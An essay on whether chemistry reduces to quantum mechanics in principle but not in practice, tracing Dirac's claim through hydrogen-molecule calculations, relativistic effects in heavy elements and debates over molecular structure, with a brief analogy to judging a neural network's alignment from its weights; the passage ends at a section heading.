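# Chemistry's reducibility to quantum mechanics in principle but not in practice, and what it suggests about neural network weights

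## Dirac's claim, and what it means to know the laws of a system

Chemistry is reducible to quantum mechanics if its facts and laws follow from the physics of electrons and atomic nuclei. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at that scale, took its modern form in the mid-1920s. In April 1929, the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* published "Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems", by the British physicist Paul Dirac. Its introduction contains a claim about chemistry that people still quote. Dirac wrote that the physical laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were "completely known", and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly gave equations "much too complicated to be soluble".

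Readers often stop there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* quotes the passage only up to this point, and *Many Electrons and the Photon Field* (2021) repeats an "oral tradition" in which Dirac declared chemistry to be at an end. His next sentence is hard to reconcile with that. Because exact solutions were out of reach, he wanted physicists to develop approximate practical methods that would explain the main features of complex atomic systems "without too much computation". *The strange history of B functions* (2008) observes that Dirac mentioned only atomic systems here, and that finding good approximations is still the central methodological problem. Dirac did a little of this work himself. According to *Paul Dirac and Early Quantum Theory*, he added a chapter on approximations to the Russian edition of his textbook at the request of the Soviet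 physicist Dmitri Ivanenko.

Dirac had little evidence for his claim in 1929. Physicists had solved the hydrogen atom exactly, and the solution matched its spectrum very closely. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London had given an approximate account of the bond in the hydrogen molecule. In *Is Chemistry Really Founded in Quantum Mechanics?*, the theoretical chemists Sutcliffe and Woolley (2020) call the evidence "rather slight" and say it probably amounted to little more than the Heitler–London work. Extending the theory from hydrogen to all of chemistry was reasonable because larger molecules involve no new kind of force. Dirac argued that because relativity matters only for fast particles, chemists could ignore it and consider only the electrical forces between charges. This is a very good approximation for water, but not for heavy atoms, for which chemists now add relativistic corrections.

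### The equation for a water molecule

A water molecule consists of one oxygen nucleus with charge +8, two hydrogen nuclei with charge +1 each, and ten electrons. Its quantum state is a wavefunction, written Ψ, which depends on the positions of all thirteen particles. Each position takes three numbers, so Ψ is a function of 39 spatial coordinates, nine for the nuclei and thirty for the electrons. Ψ is a single function that assigns a value to each complete arrangement of the particles, rather than a set of thirteen separate functions, one per particle.

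The physics enters through the Hamiltonian, the operator that represents the molecule's energy. With capital **R** for the positions of nuclei and small **r** for those of electrons, it reads:

$$
H = -\sum_{k}\frac{\hbar^2}{2M_k}\nabla_k^2 \;-\; \sum_{i}\frac{\hbar^2}{2m}\nabla_i^2 \;-\; \sum_{k,i}\frac{Z_k e^2}{4\pi\epsilon_0|\mathbf r_i-\mathbf R_k|} \;+\; \sum_{i<j}\frac{e^2}{4\pi\epsilon_0|\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_j|} \;+\; \sum_{k<l}\frac{Z_k Z_l e^2}{4\pi\epsilon_0|\mathbf R_k-\mathbf R_l|}
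$$

The first sum is the kinetic energy of the nuclei, and the second is that of the electrons. In both, ∇² measures how sharply the wavefunction curves as one particle changes position, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and M_k and m are the masses of nucleus k and of an electron. The third sum is the attraction between every nucleus, of charge Z_k, and every electron, which grows stronger as the distance between them shrinks. The fourth is the repulsion between electrons, and the fifth is the repulsion between nuclei. In these last three sums, e is the charge of a proton and ε₀ is a constant that sets the strength of electrical forces.

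For water this comes to 13 kinetic terms, 30 attractions between electrons and nuclei, 45 repulsions between electrons and 3 between nuclei, or 91 terms in all. Physicists have measured every constant in them. No bond, angle or shape appears in the expression, and a chemist can write it down from the list of particles alone.

The Schrödinger equation then takes the short form

$$H\Psi = E\Psi$$

Solving it means finding the functions Ψ that H only multiplies by a number, E. There are many such functions, and each describes a state of the molecule with a definite energy. (Electrons also have spin, a property with two values, and Ψ must change sign whenever two electrons trade places. Dirac's paper is mainly about the consequences of such exchanges between identical particles.) The state with the lowest energy is the ground state, and an undisturbed molecule is normally in it. The squared magnitude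 of Ψ gives the probability of finding the particles in a given arrangement. One can also use Ψ to calculate the average value of any measurable quantity, such as how unevenly the charge is spread across the molecule. Differences between the energies give the frequencies of light that water absorbs. Comparing the lowest energy of the molecule with that of its separated pieces gives the energy needed to break it up.

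That covers much of the chemistry of water, but not all of it. Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, separates two steps that people tend to group together as "reduction", one from a substance to its molecules and the other from molecules to their physical basis. Boiling is a property of the substance, so to calculate a boiling point from first principles, a chemist would need the Hamiltonian of very many molecules together, as well as statistical mechanics.

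The obstacle Dirac had in mind comes from the 45 repulsions between water's ten electrons. Because of them, each electron's behaviour depends on where the other nine are, so the electronic problem can't be split into ten one-electron problems. Exact closed-form solutions exist for the hydrogen atom and other systems with a single electron, but nobody has found one for water. A table of water's Ψ that sampled each coordinate at only ten values would have 10³⁹ entries.

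### The Born–Oppenheimer procedure

Chemists almost never try to solve the full equation. They start with an approximation that Max Born and J. Robert Oppenheimer published in 1927, two years before Dirac's paper. The approximation is best understood as a procedure.

For water it starts with a choice of geometry: a length for each of the two links between oxygen and hydrogen, and an angle between them. The chemist holds the nuclei still at those positions, which removes their kinetic energy from the Hamiltonian and turns **R** from a variable into a set of constants. What remains is an equation for the ten electrons alone, in thirty coordinates:

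$$H_{\text{el}}(\mathbf R)\,\psi(\mathbf r;\mathbf R) = E_{\text{el}}(\mathbf R)\,\psi(\mathbf r;\mathbf R)$$

Its solution gives one energy for that geometry, including the repulsion between the nuclei. The chemist then shifts the nuclei a little and solves again. Sliding or turning the whole molecule doesn't change the energy, so three numbers are enough to describe any geometry of water. Trying ten values of each would take a thousand electronic calculations. A smooth function fitted through the results is the potential energy surface. Finally, the chemist restores the kinetic energy of the nuclei and solves a second Schrödinger equation for their motion, in which this surface gives their potential energy.

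Most recognisable chemistry follows from the shape of the surface. Its lowest point gives the geometry of the stable molecule, which for water is bent at an angle of about 104.5 degrees. The curvature around that point determines how the molecule vibrates. The surface for a reaction has several low points, some for the starting molecules and others for the products, and the height of the lowest pass between them largely determines how fast the reaction goes.

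The approximation works because nuclei are much heavier than electrons. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, has more than 1,800 times the mass of an electron, so the electrons adjust almost at once to the positions of the nuclei. The approximation breaks down where two electronic energies are close together, because a small movement of the nuclei can then shift the electrons from one state to another. In such regions chemists have to treat several surfaces together.

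Chemists depart from this recipe in one way that bears on reduction. In principle they would try every placement of the nuclei, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they use what they already know about a molecule's structure, meaning the arrangement of atoms and bonds they assign to it, and calculate only for the placements they think relevant. For water this mostly saves effort, but a protein has thousands of nuclei, and the calculation would be impossible without this knowledge. Sutcliffe and Woolley make the deeper objection that nobody has properly derived the step of holding the nuclei still from the full equation, and some philosophers use this objection to argue against reduction.

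### Three things "reducible" can mean

In philosophy, reduction means accounting for one science's facts and laws using another's, not the gain of electrons that chemists usually mean by the word. The claim that chemistry reduces to quantum mechanics can mean at least three things.

One claim, about what exists, is that a water molecule is nothing more than its nuclei and electrons, and that their physical properties determine all its chemical ones. Philosophers call this ontological reduction. It can be true even if nobody can derive the chemical properties from the physical ones.

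Another claim is that the laws of chemistry follow logically from those of quantum mechanics. Most discussion of this claim goes back to the American philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose *The Structure of Science* (1961) treats reduction as the explanation of one theory by another and sets two conditions. The laws of the reduced theory must be derivable from the reducing theory, and the vocabularies of the two must connect. Connecting them is easy when both theories use the same terms, as when Newton's mechanics accounts for Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It is harder for chemistry, because "bond", "acid" and "element" do not occur in the Hamiltonian. A law about acids cannot be derived from premises that never mention acids, so Nagel requires extra premises, known as bridge principles, that tie each such term to the vocabulary of physics.

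Some bridge principles are easy to supply. An oxygen atom is an atom whose nucleus has charge +8. The bond angle in water is the angle at the oxygen nucleus when the nuclei sit at the lowest point of the energy surface, and a chemist who accepts that principle can then try to derive the figure of 104.5 degrees. "Acid" is harder, because chemists use more than one definition and pick the one that suits the reaction. How much this matters depends on how strict the derivation has to be. The philosopher Hilary Putnam accepted derivations that yield laws only approximately, provided the error can be specified.

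The remaining claim is that people can, in practice, calculate the chemical facts they want from the equation with the time and computing power they have. This claim has to specify the system, the accuracy and the date. It can be true for the shape of a water molecule but false for the folding of a protein, or true at one level of accuracy but false at a finer one. *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) notes that what counts as "too much computation", in Dirac's wording, has changed radically since 1929, while the laws he relied on have stayed in place.

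Someone who says that chemistry is reducible in principle but not in practice affirms the claim about existence, the claim about derivation, or both, and denies the claim about calculation. Dirac seems to have affirmed both. He spoke of laws and their exact application, which suggests derivation, and it would be odd to think that the laws of physics yield all of chemistry while believing that molecules contain something extra. Others affirm less. The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin accepts that nobody has derived chemistry from quantum mechanics, but argues that the chemical elements still reduce to physical properties because they form a discrete series built from combinations of more basic things. Calculation is also possible without derivation, since a formula fitted to laboratory data may predict reaction energies well even if nobody has derived it from anything.

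So although the claims are logically separate, the evidence for them overlaps. The obvious way to show that a chemical fact follows from the Schrödinger equation is to calculate it from that equation. Eric Scerri, another philosopher of chemistry, requires the calculation to start from first principles and use no experimental input. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hendry and his colleague Paul Needham see a similar link between derivation and existence, since successful derivations are a main reason for believing that nothing else exists. Where calculation is impossible, the claim that chemistry is reducible in principle has to rest on extrapolation from smaller systems where calculation has worked. Dirac extrapolated from hydrogen. Extrapolating is much safer now because calculation has worked for a far larger set of molecules, but the claim still goes beyond what has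 been calculated.

### A second system with a known law

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is also a system whose law is written down. It is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as a passage of text turned into numbers, and θ stands for the weights, the numbers set by training. The architecture determines how the weights and the input combine. For example, a single unit of a network might compute max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5), where 2, −1 and 0.5 are weights. For the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 it returns 5.5, and for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 it returns 0. A large language model chains together an enormous number of similarly simple steps, with billions of weights or more. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

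Anyone who has a network's weights and architecture has everything needed to compute a forward pass. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend this point to training in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The architecture, data, objective and weight-update rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every intermediate value. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than hidden information, much as Dirac thought about chemistry.

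Unlike the chemist, someone who holds a network's weights can carry out the exact calculation for any single input, and does so each time the network runs. But people most want to know whether a powerful network is aligned, meaning whether it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. That depends on what it does with inputs nobody has tried, and there are too many of these to run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs only twenty pieces long. The word "intend" also doesn't appear in the weights, just as "acid" doesn't appear in the Hamiltonian. Someone who has every number in θ and wants to know whether the network is aligned may therefore be in the same position as the chemist, a better one, or a worse one.

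## The view that the laws are complete and only the calculation is hard

The best evidence for Dirac's claim comes from systems small enough to solve, where people can calculate a quantity from the masses and charges of the particles and compare it with a laboratory measurement. The usual test case is the hydrogen molecule, which has two protons and two electrons, and the usual quantity is its dissociation energy, the energy needed to split it into two hydrogen atoms.

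### The hydrogen molecule

Spectroscopists state this energy in wavenumbers (cm⁻¹) because they infer it from the light that the molecule absorbs. One kilocalorie per mole is about 350 cm⁻¹. Chemists call an error of that size "chemical accuracy" because it is small enough for useful predictions of reaction rates. The dissociation energy of hydrogen is about 36,118 cm⁻¹, or 103 kilocalories per mole.

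A wrong theory can fail this test badly. In 1913 Niels Bohr extended his early model of the hydrogen atom to the hydrogen molecule and calculated a dissociation energy of about 21,000 cm⁻¹, while Irving Langmuir's measurements gave about 46,000. *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (Doran, Roth and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Bohr attributed the mismatch to Langmuir's indirect method. Both values were far from the 100 to 110 kilocalories per mole (about 35,000 to 38,500 cm⁻¹) on which chemists' measurements had converged by the mid-1920s.

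Heitler and London applied the Schrödinger equation to the hydrogen molecule in 1927. They placed the known wavefunction of a single hydrogen atom on each nucleus and combined the two ways of assigning the electrons to the atoms. The calculated energy fell as the atoms approached and rose again when they came too close, so the theory gave a stable bond. The calculated bond strength was about 18,000 cm⁻¹, half the true value.

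The variational principle made it possible to reduce that error. It states that any trial wavefunction gives an energy at or above the true ground-state energy. A calculation like Heitler and London's can therefore make the bond too weak but never too strong, and the trial function with the lowest energy gives the best estimate. In 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge used a function of 13 terms, some of which included the distance between the two electrons to describe how they avoid each other. They calculated a bond energy of 36,104 cm⁻¹, with an uncertainty of 105. Soon afterwards Hans Beutler measured 36,116, with an uncertainty of 6. The difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in James and Coolidge's result, so the close agreement was partly luck.

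The next advance needed electronic computers. In the mid-1960s the Polish chemists Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a dissociation energy of 36,117.4 cm⁻¹, including small corrections for relativity and the motion of the nuclei. The best measurement, by Gerhard Herzberg and André Monfils in Ottawa, was 36,113.0, with a stated uncertainty of 0.3. The disagreement was tiny by chemical standards, about an eightieth of a kilocalorie per mole. But as Puchalski, Moszyński and Komasa (2023) explain in *From the Kołos-Wolniewicz calculations to the quantum-electrodynamic treatment of the hydrogen molecule*, the calculated energy of the molecule lay below the one deduced from experiment, which the variational principle forbids. Kołos and Wolniewicz repeated the work with more precise arithmetic and found the same discrepancy. Herzberg then recorded new spectra with a larger instrument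 and gas cooled to the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In *The dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (1970) he reported that overlapping lines and poor resolution had affected the earlier work more than anyone had suspected. The revised measurement agreed with the calculation.

Since then both sides have added digits. The table compares the main calculations with the value that Doran and colleagues measured, 36,118.0696646 cm⁻¹.

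| Calculation | Result (cm⁻¹) | Distance from the 2026 measurement (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Heitler and London, 1927 | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |
| James and Coolidge, 1933 | 36,104 | 14 |
| Kołos and Wolniewicz, 1960s | 36,117.4 | 0.7 |
| Wolniewicz, 1995 | 36,118.069 | 0.0007 |
| Puchalski and colleagues, 2018 | 36,118.069632 | 0.00003 |

The last gap is about one part in a billion, roughly the size of the calculation's uncertainty. *Nonadiabatic QED correction to the dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule* (2018) breaks the total into parts. The Schrödinger equation alone gives 36,118.7977 cm⁻¹. Relativity lowers this by 0.5312, and the leading correction from quantum electrodynamics (QED), the quantum theory of charges and light, lowers it by another 0.1949. Smaller terms account for the remaining 0.002. So for hydrogen, the equation Dirac recommended to chemists is wrong by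 about 0.002 kilocalories per mole. Physicists don't fit the corrections to the hydrogen result, since the inputs are constants measured in other experiments.

Agreement between theory and experiment at this level tends to come and go. *Dissociation energy of the hydrogen molecule at 10⁻⁹ accuracy* (Cheng and Hussels, 2018) reported a measurement that conflicted with the calculations of the time. *Benchmarking theory with an improved measurement of the ionization and dissociation energies* (2019) describes how a better calculation and another measurement removed the conflict. By 2022 small discrepancies had reappeared for the forms of hydrogen that contain deuterium, and in 2025 the Warsaw physicist Krzysztof Pachucki claimed that his calculation resolved the mismatches with the most precise measurements. Theory and experiment still differ by nine times their combined uncertainty for a long-lived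 excited state of helium, the other two-electron system that theorists can treat this precisely. Doran and colleagues want someone to calculate the next QED term for hydrogen, in case it exposes a fault in how theorists treat two-electron systems. Such a fault would interest physicists a good deal but would hardly matter for chemistry, because the helium discrepancy is more than twenty million times smaller than chemical accuracy.

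The hydrogen work also answers Sutcliffe and Woolley's objection to holding the nuclei still, at least for this molecule, because theorists can solve for all four particles together instead. *Integrals for relativistic nonadiabatic energies of H2 in exponential basis* (2024) reports that such solutions of the Schrödinger equation reach a relative accuracy of 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁴. At that accuracy, the lack of a closed formula makes little difference.

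Larger molecules still need the Born–Oppenheimer step. Hasok Chang, Olimpia Lombardi and Nancy Cartwright argue that this step violates quantum mechanics, because a nucleus held still has both an exact position and zero momentum, contrary to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. If so, a successful calculation would owe part of its success to classical physics. Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2026), in *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*, reply that the procedure never assumes that nuclei have both. Its second step gives the nuclei a wavefunction of their own, with spread-out positions and non-zero kinetic energy. It assumes only that this kinetic energy is small compared with that of the electrons. Their reply seems right, because a chemist who tabulates energies at fixed positions has not claimed that the nuclei sit there. They grant that this doesn't establish that chemistry reduces to physics,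 since the procedure doesn't cover all of chemistry.

### Methylene

Hydrogen is an easy case, and a sceptic could say that theorists knew roughly what answer to aim for. They didn't know this for methylene (CH₂), a molecule of one carbon atom and two hydrogens that survives for only a few millionths of a second in most reactions. Herzberg spent eighteen years trying to record its spectrum, according to science.ca's *Gerhard Herzberg Physical Chemistry*. When he succeeded in 1959, he concluded that the molecule was straight or nearly so in its ground state, with an angle of about 180 degrees at the carbon.

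In 1960 J. M. Foster and S. F. Boys calculated a bond angle of 129 degrees for methylene. Few chemists trusted a rough calculation on an early computer over Herzberg's spectrum. Ten years later Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer repeated the calculation with better wavefunctions and got 135 degrees. Two groups then measured how methylene trapped in frozen solids responded to a magnetic field, and found that the molecule was bent at about 136 degrees. In 1971 Herzberg and John Johns re-examined the original spectrum and showed that a bent molecule was also consistent with it. The accepted angle is now about 134 degrees.

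A second dispute concerned the energy gap between two low-lying states of methylene, a triplet, in which two electrons have parallel spins, and a singlet, in which they are paired. The triplet is lower, and the size of the gap affects how methylene reacts. Calculations in 1972 put the gap near 11 kilocalories per mole. In 1976 a group in Colorado used a laser to knock electrons off negatively charged methylene ions, measured the electrons' energies and reported a gap of 19.5. Theorists could not get a figure close to that, and some suggested that the ions had been vibrating, which would add misleading peaks to the data. New measurements in 1983 and 1984 gave about 9 and confirmed that the ions had been vibrating.

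These results are stronger evidence than agreement with a known answer, because experiments at the time disagreed with them, so nobody could have adjusted the calculations to match. The calculations were not especially accurate, though. A gap of 11 kilocalories per mole is still two too high, twice the error that chemical accuracy allows. And chemists retell the methylene story because the theorists were right, so it provides little evidence about how often calculations of that period were wrong.

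### Relativity and heavy atoms

Dirac's view that chemists could ignore relativity is wrong for heavy elements. A lead nucleus has a charge of +82, and the innermost electrons around it move at about 60 per cent of the speed of light. Relativity shrinks some orbitals (the one-electron states that chemists use to describe atoms) and lowers their energy, including the outer 6s orbital, which takes part in lead's reactions.

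Ahuja, Blomqvist and colleagues (2010), in *Relativity and the lead-acid battery*, calculated how relativity affects the voltage of a car battery's cells. They worked out the energies of the solid reactants with and without relativity. The average cell voltage was 0.39 volts without it and 2.13 volts with it, against a measured 2.11. Most of the difference came from lead dioxide, the material of the positive electrode. The paper ends with the remark that "cars start due to relativity". On its figures, a six-cell car battery would deliver a little over 2 volts without relativity, instead of 12.

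The close match makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is. The four relativistic calculations ranged from 2.02 to 2.27 volts, all treated the electrons approximately, and the energy of the liquid acid came from experiment. But relativity contributed between 1.69 and 1.81 volts in every one. It also explains why there is no tin battery, even though tin sits directly above lead in the periodic table and has similar chemistry. When relativity was left out of the calculation for a simplified reaction between the metal and its dioxide, lead behaved much like tin.

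Mercury is a similar case. Florent Calvo and colleagues simulated its melting in 2013 and found that relativity lowers the melting point from 355 to 250 kelvin. In 2017, Krista Steenbergen and colleagues used a more accurate method and found a drop from 402 to 241 kelvin. The measured value is 234 kelvin, or −39 °C. In both studies, mercury would be solid at room temperature without relativity.

This refutes Dirac's advice to chemists but not his claim that the laws were known, since he had published the relativistic equation for the electron himself in 1928. QED is a stronger objection to that claim. Physicists completed it only in the late 1940s, so the laws were not "completely known" in 1929. But its largest correction in hydrogen is about 0.0006 kilocalories per mole, so its absence made almost no difference to chemistry.

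If supporters of this view could add any physics they liked whenever a calculation gave the wrong answer, no result could count against it. The defence avoids this problem because the additions come from outside chemistry. The speed of light and the charge of the lead nucleus, for example, were known long before anyone calculated the voltage of a battery. A correction that chemists had to fit to chemical data and that no physics experiment supported would be a real problem for Dirac's claim.

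### The order in which orbitals fill

One of the best-known objections to this view starts from the periodic table, which looks like the view's greatest success. Two whole numbers label each orbital: n, which is 1 or more, and l, which runs from 0 to n − 1. Chemists write l = 0, 1, 2 and 3 as s, p, d and f. Quantum mechanics fixes how many electrons a set of orbitals with the same n and l can hold. The number is 2(2l + 1), or 2, 6, 10 and 14 for s, p, d and f. Deriving the rows of the table also requires the order in which the orbitals fill as the elements get heavier. The textbook rule is that orbitals fill in order of increasing n + l, with the smaller n first when two sums are equal. The 4s orbital (4 + 0 = 4) therefore fills before 3d (3 + 2 = 5), which is why potassium and calcium come before the metals from scandium to zinc.

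In 1969 the Swedish quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin pointed out that nobody had derived this rule from first principles. Scerri used this point as part of his case against reduction. He argued that if chemists found the order from the properties of the elements and then wrote it into the theory, the theory has not explained the periodic table's structure.

One reply is that the Madelung rule isn't strictly true, so nobody should expect to derive it. About twenty elements break it, including chromium, which has five 3d electrons and one 4s electron where the rule requires four and two. On this view, quantum mechanics has to give the ground state of each atom, which chemists can calculate one atom at a time. Scerri answered that a hundred separate calculations do not amount to a general explanation of the pattern.

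A stronger reply is that orbitals are themselves an approximation. Because electrons repel one another, an atom's exact wavefunction does not assign each electron its own orbital. The order of the orbitals also depends on the atom's charge. The next electron added to a scandium nucleus with 18 electrons goes into 3d, not 4s, even though 4s is full in calcium, the element before it. A rule about the order in which orbitals fill is therefore a useful summary of many approximate results, and its lack of a strict proof is no more alarming than it is for other rules of thumb. This reply still does not give the general explanation Scerri wants.

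In 1994 Scerri argued that chemistry had not been reduced to quantum mechanics, even approximately, partly because chemists could judge the error in their calculations only by comparing them with experiment. That objection no longer holds for hydrogen, since theorists now estimate the error from the size of the terms they leave out. In a 2016 essay on his changing views, Scerri described himself as more sympathetic to reduction than he had been. Huggett and colleagues consider two of his papers, from 2012 and 2025, close in spirit to their own defence of quantum chemistry.

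### From small molecules to large ones

All of this evidence comes from small systems or from approximate methods. The computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so nobody can check a protein the way theorists have checked hydrogen. For large molecules, the view rests on extrapolation.

The main support for extrapolating is the form of the Hamiltonian, in which every term involves either one particle or one pair. A larger molecule has many more terms, but they are of the same five kinds, all of which appear in the hydrogen molecule. Hydrogen barely tests, however, the rule that the wavefunction changes sign when two electrons trade places, which restricts electrons much more once there are three or more. Slightly larger systems test it better. *Rovibrational computations for the He2 a 3Σu+ state* (Margócsy, Rácsai and colleagues, 2025) reports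 the energy curve of an excited molecule of two helium atoms, with four electrons, calculated to better than one part in a million. The results agree closely with the molecule's measured spectrum.

Calculations become less accurate as systems grow. Two hydrogen fluoride molecules, with twenty electrons in total, hold together weakly, and separating them takes 1,062 cm⁻¹. *High-Resolution Infrared Synchrotron Investigation of (HCN)2* describes a calculation by Pavel Hobza and colleagues, made without fitting to experiment, that came out 25 cm⁻¹ too low. The error, about 2 per cent or 0.07 kilocalories per mole, is known to come from the approximate treatment of the molecules' vibrations. If the laws were incomplete, one would expect some errors to remain however much chemists improved their approximations. In the cases above, the chemically significant disagreements went away when someone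 improved a calculation or corrected a measurement.

A property found only in large collections of particles need not involve a new law that takes effect at that scale. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives many examples of wholes with properties that their parts lack, such as the shine of gold, which a single gold atom does not have. He defines emergence by this novelty alone and leaves open whether emergent properties must also be irreducible. A single lead atom has no voltage, yet the battery calculation obtained one from electrons and nuclei with only a little experimental input.

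The success of quantum mechanics with small molecules is therefore good evidence that large molecules contain no additional forces, but weaker evidence that their properties can be derived from the theory. A hydrogen molecule has no shape beyond the distance between its two nuclei, so successful calculations for hydrogen don't show whether the full equation for a larger molecule, given its symmetries, yields the structure that chemists assign to it.

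## The view that molecular structure cannot be derived even in principle

Ethanol and dimethyl ether share the formula C₂H₆O. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, boils at 78 °C, while dimethyl ether, a spray-can propellant, boils at about −24 °C. Chemists explain the difference by structure. In ethanol, the two carbon atoms are bonded to each other and one hydrogen is bonded to the oxygen. In dimethyl ether, the oxygen lies between the carbons and all six hydrogens are bonded to carbon. Substances with the same atoms in different arrangements are called isomers.

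Ethanol and dimethyl ether each consist of 9 nuclei and 26 electrons, so they have the same 630-term Hamiltonian, which does not specify which of the two molecules the particles form. Some chemists and philosophers conclude that no one could derive the two structures from this Hamiltonian, even with unlimited computing power. If they are right, Dirac was wrong to think that the difficulty of solving the equations is the only obstacle to deriving chemistry from the laws of quantum mechanics.

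### The symmetry problem

A shared Hamiltonian is a weak objection by itself, because the two isomers could be different states of the same 35 particles, just as the hydrogen atom has many states under one Hamiltonian. The more serious objection concerns symmetry. The C₂H₆O Hamiltonian stays the same if one rotates all the particles together, reflects them in a mirror or swaps two identical nuclei. The probabilities in its exact ground state have the same symmetries, but the structures that chemists draw do not. The philosopher Olimpia Lombardi and her colleagues in Buenos Aires consider this mismatch the main obstacle to reducing molecular structure, as they explain in *What are we talking about when we discuss the Born-Oppenheimer approximation?* (2025).

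Ethanol has one hydrogen on the oxygen, two on the nearer carbon and three on the farther one, and hydrogens in different positions react differently. Sutcliffe and Woolley point out that chemists routinely give identical atoms different roles in this way. But the six protons are interchangeable in the exact wavefunction, so each has a one-in-six chance of being the one on the oxygen.

Hendry uses hydrogen chloride to illustrate rotation. The molecule's negative charge is concentrated towards the chlorine end, and chemists use this lopsidedness to explain its acidity and boiling point. Physicists measure the lopsidedness by the dipole moment, which has a size and a direction. In every exact stationary state of an isolated hydrogen chloride molecule, the average dipole moment is zero.

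A wavefunction can have both of these symmetries and still contain information about how the particles are arranged relative to one another. The average dipole is zero because the wavefunction covers all orientations equally, much as the average position of a clock's hand over twelve hours is the centre of the dial. But the distance between the two nuclei and the excess of negative charge near the chlorine are the same in every orientation. Similarly, it can be certain that some proton is close to ethanol's oxygen even though this is not certain of any particular proton. Reflection is a harder case because a molecule and its mirror image have the same distances between their particles.

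### Hund's paradox

A molecule is chiral, or handed, if no rotation turns it into its mirror image, just as no rotation turns a left glove into a right one. Sugars, amino acids and many drugs are chiral. In 1927 the German physicist Friedrich Hund noticed that quantum mechanics seems to leave no room for them. The left-handed and right-handed forms have equal energies, and the exact states of lowest energy are equal combinations of the two:

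$$\psi_{\pm} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\psi_L \pm \psi_R\right)$$

Each of these is a superposition, a single quantum state that combines both forms. A molecule in such a state would not rotate polarised light, but a solution of ordinary sugar does.

The traditional answer depends on tunnelling, the passage of a quantum system through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. A left-handed molecule is not in a stationary state, so it tunnels to the right-handed form and back, with a frequency equal to the energy difference between ψ₊ and ψ₋ divided by Planck's constant. According to *Distinguishability and Chiral Stability* (2010), physicists at first attributed the stability of chiral molecules to an extremely small energy difference, which makes the tunnelling time very long.

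The tunnelling frequencies vary enormously. Ammonia is not chiral, but it has two umbrella-shaped mirror-image forms, with the nitrogen on one side or the other of its three hydrogens. McKenzie gives the energy differences for ammonia and for its heavier relative phosphine, in which nobody has observed the tunnelling. *Hund's paradox and the collisional stabilization of chiral molecules* (Trost and Hornberger, 2008) gives the frequency for D₂S₂, a chiral molecule of two deuterium and two sulphur atoms.

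| Molecule | Energy difference (cm⁻¹) | Full cycles between the forms |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 0.8 | 24 billion per second |
| Phosphine (estimate) | 0.00000001 | 300 per second |
| D₂S₂ | 0.000000006 | 176 per second |
| Any molecule that needs a year per cycle | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 per year |

An isolated D₂S₂ molecule would therefore switch from one handedness to the other in about three thousandths of a second. If slow tunnelling is the whole reason a sugar keeps its handedness for years on a shelf, the sugar's energy difference must be smaller than the one in the last row. This is plausible, because the difference shrinks roughly exponentially as the barrier gets higher and wider. Phosphine's barrier is about seven times as high as ammonia's, and its energy difference is about eighty million times smaller.

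But as Trost and Hornberger object, slow tunnelling explains only why a molecule that is already left-handed stays so. Quantum mechanics equally allows superpositions of the two forms, and slow tunnelling doesn't explain why chemists find only left-handed and right-handed molecules.

One proposed answer is the weak nuclear force, which the molecular Hamiltonian leaves out. This force distinguishes left from right and should give the two forms very slightly different energies. If this difference is much larger than the one due to tunnelling, the exact stationary states are left-handed and right-handed. *Chiral environment effects on the dynamics of a central chiral molecule* (2025) traces this proposal to Harris and Stodolsky in 1978 and treats it as one of the two main candidates, along with the influence of a molecule's surroundings. Like relativity in the lead battery, the weak force would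 amend Dirac's equation without adding anything from chemistry. But it can't explain the case of D₂S₂ if tunnelling there is as fast as calculated.

### From Woolley to Hendry

In 1978 the theoretical chemist Guy Woolley published "Must a Molecule Have a Shape?" in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. He called molecular structure "the central dogma of molecular science" and argued that an isolated molecule in an exact stationary state need not have one. In his view, a molecule's shape depends on its circumstances, including how it was prepared and what surrounds it.

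The Swiss chemist Hans Primas thought the Born–Oppenheimer procedure did more than simplify the mathematics. In quantum mechanics, the states of electrons and nuclei are correlated, or entangled, so neither group has a complete state of its own. Primas held that a shape such as benzene's hexagon appears only when chemists disregard these correlations, and that disregarding them replaces quantum mechanics with a qualitatively new theory. McKenzie answers that physicists can calculate the amount of entanglement, and that the estimate for benzene is very small.

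Löwdin was more cautious in 1989, writing that the Hamiltonian provides little "obvious information or guidance" about atoms or isomers, since it assigns no electron to any nucleus. Sutcliffe and Woolley wrote in 2015 that chemists can extract a structure if they fix the nuclei and have a good idea of what they are looking for, but that otherwise probably nobody would guess it was there. Both remarks may be true without supporting the claim that structure cannot be derived, just as theorems of geometry follow from the axioms even though few people would guess most of them.

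Hendry goes further than the chemists and argues for strong emergence, the view that a molecule's structure has effects beyond those of the forces between its particles. He bases this on the claim that calculations on complex molecules "simply assume the facts about molecular structure that ought to be explained". He contrasts the full Hamiltonian, which adds up the attractions and repulsions between every pair of particles, with the ones chemists use, which already contain a structure. If only the second kind describes how the particles in ethanol behave, then the molecule as a whole constrains its parts, an effect philosophers call downward causation.

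Someone can accept Woolley's and Löwdin's remarks about derivation and still believe that a molecule is nothing but its nuclei and electrons. Hendry rejects that belief too. His conclusion needs more support than theirs, because chemists' reliance on a convenient Hamiltonian is weak evidence that it, rather than the full Hamiltonian, governs the particles.

### The dispute over holding the nuclei still

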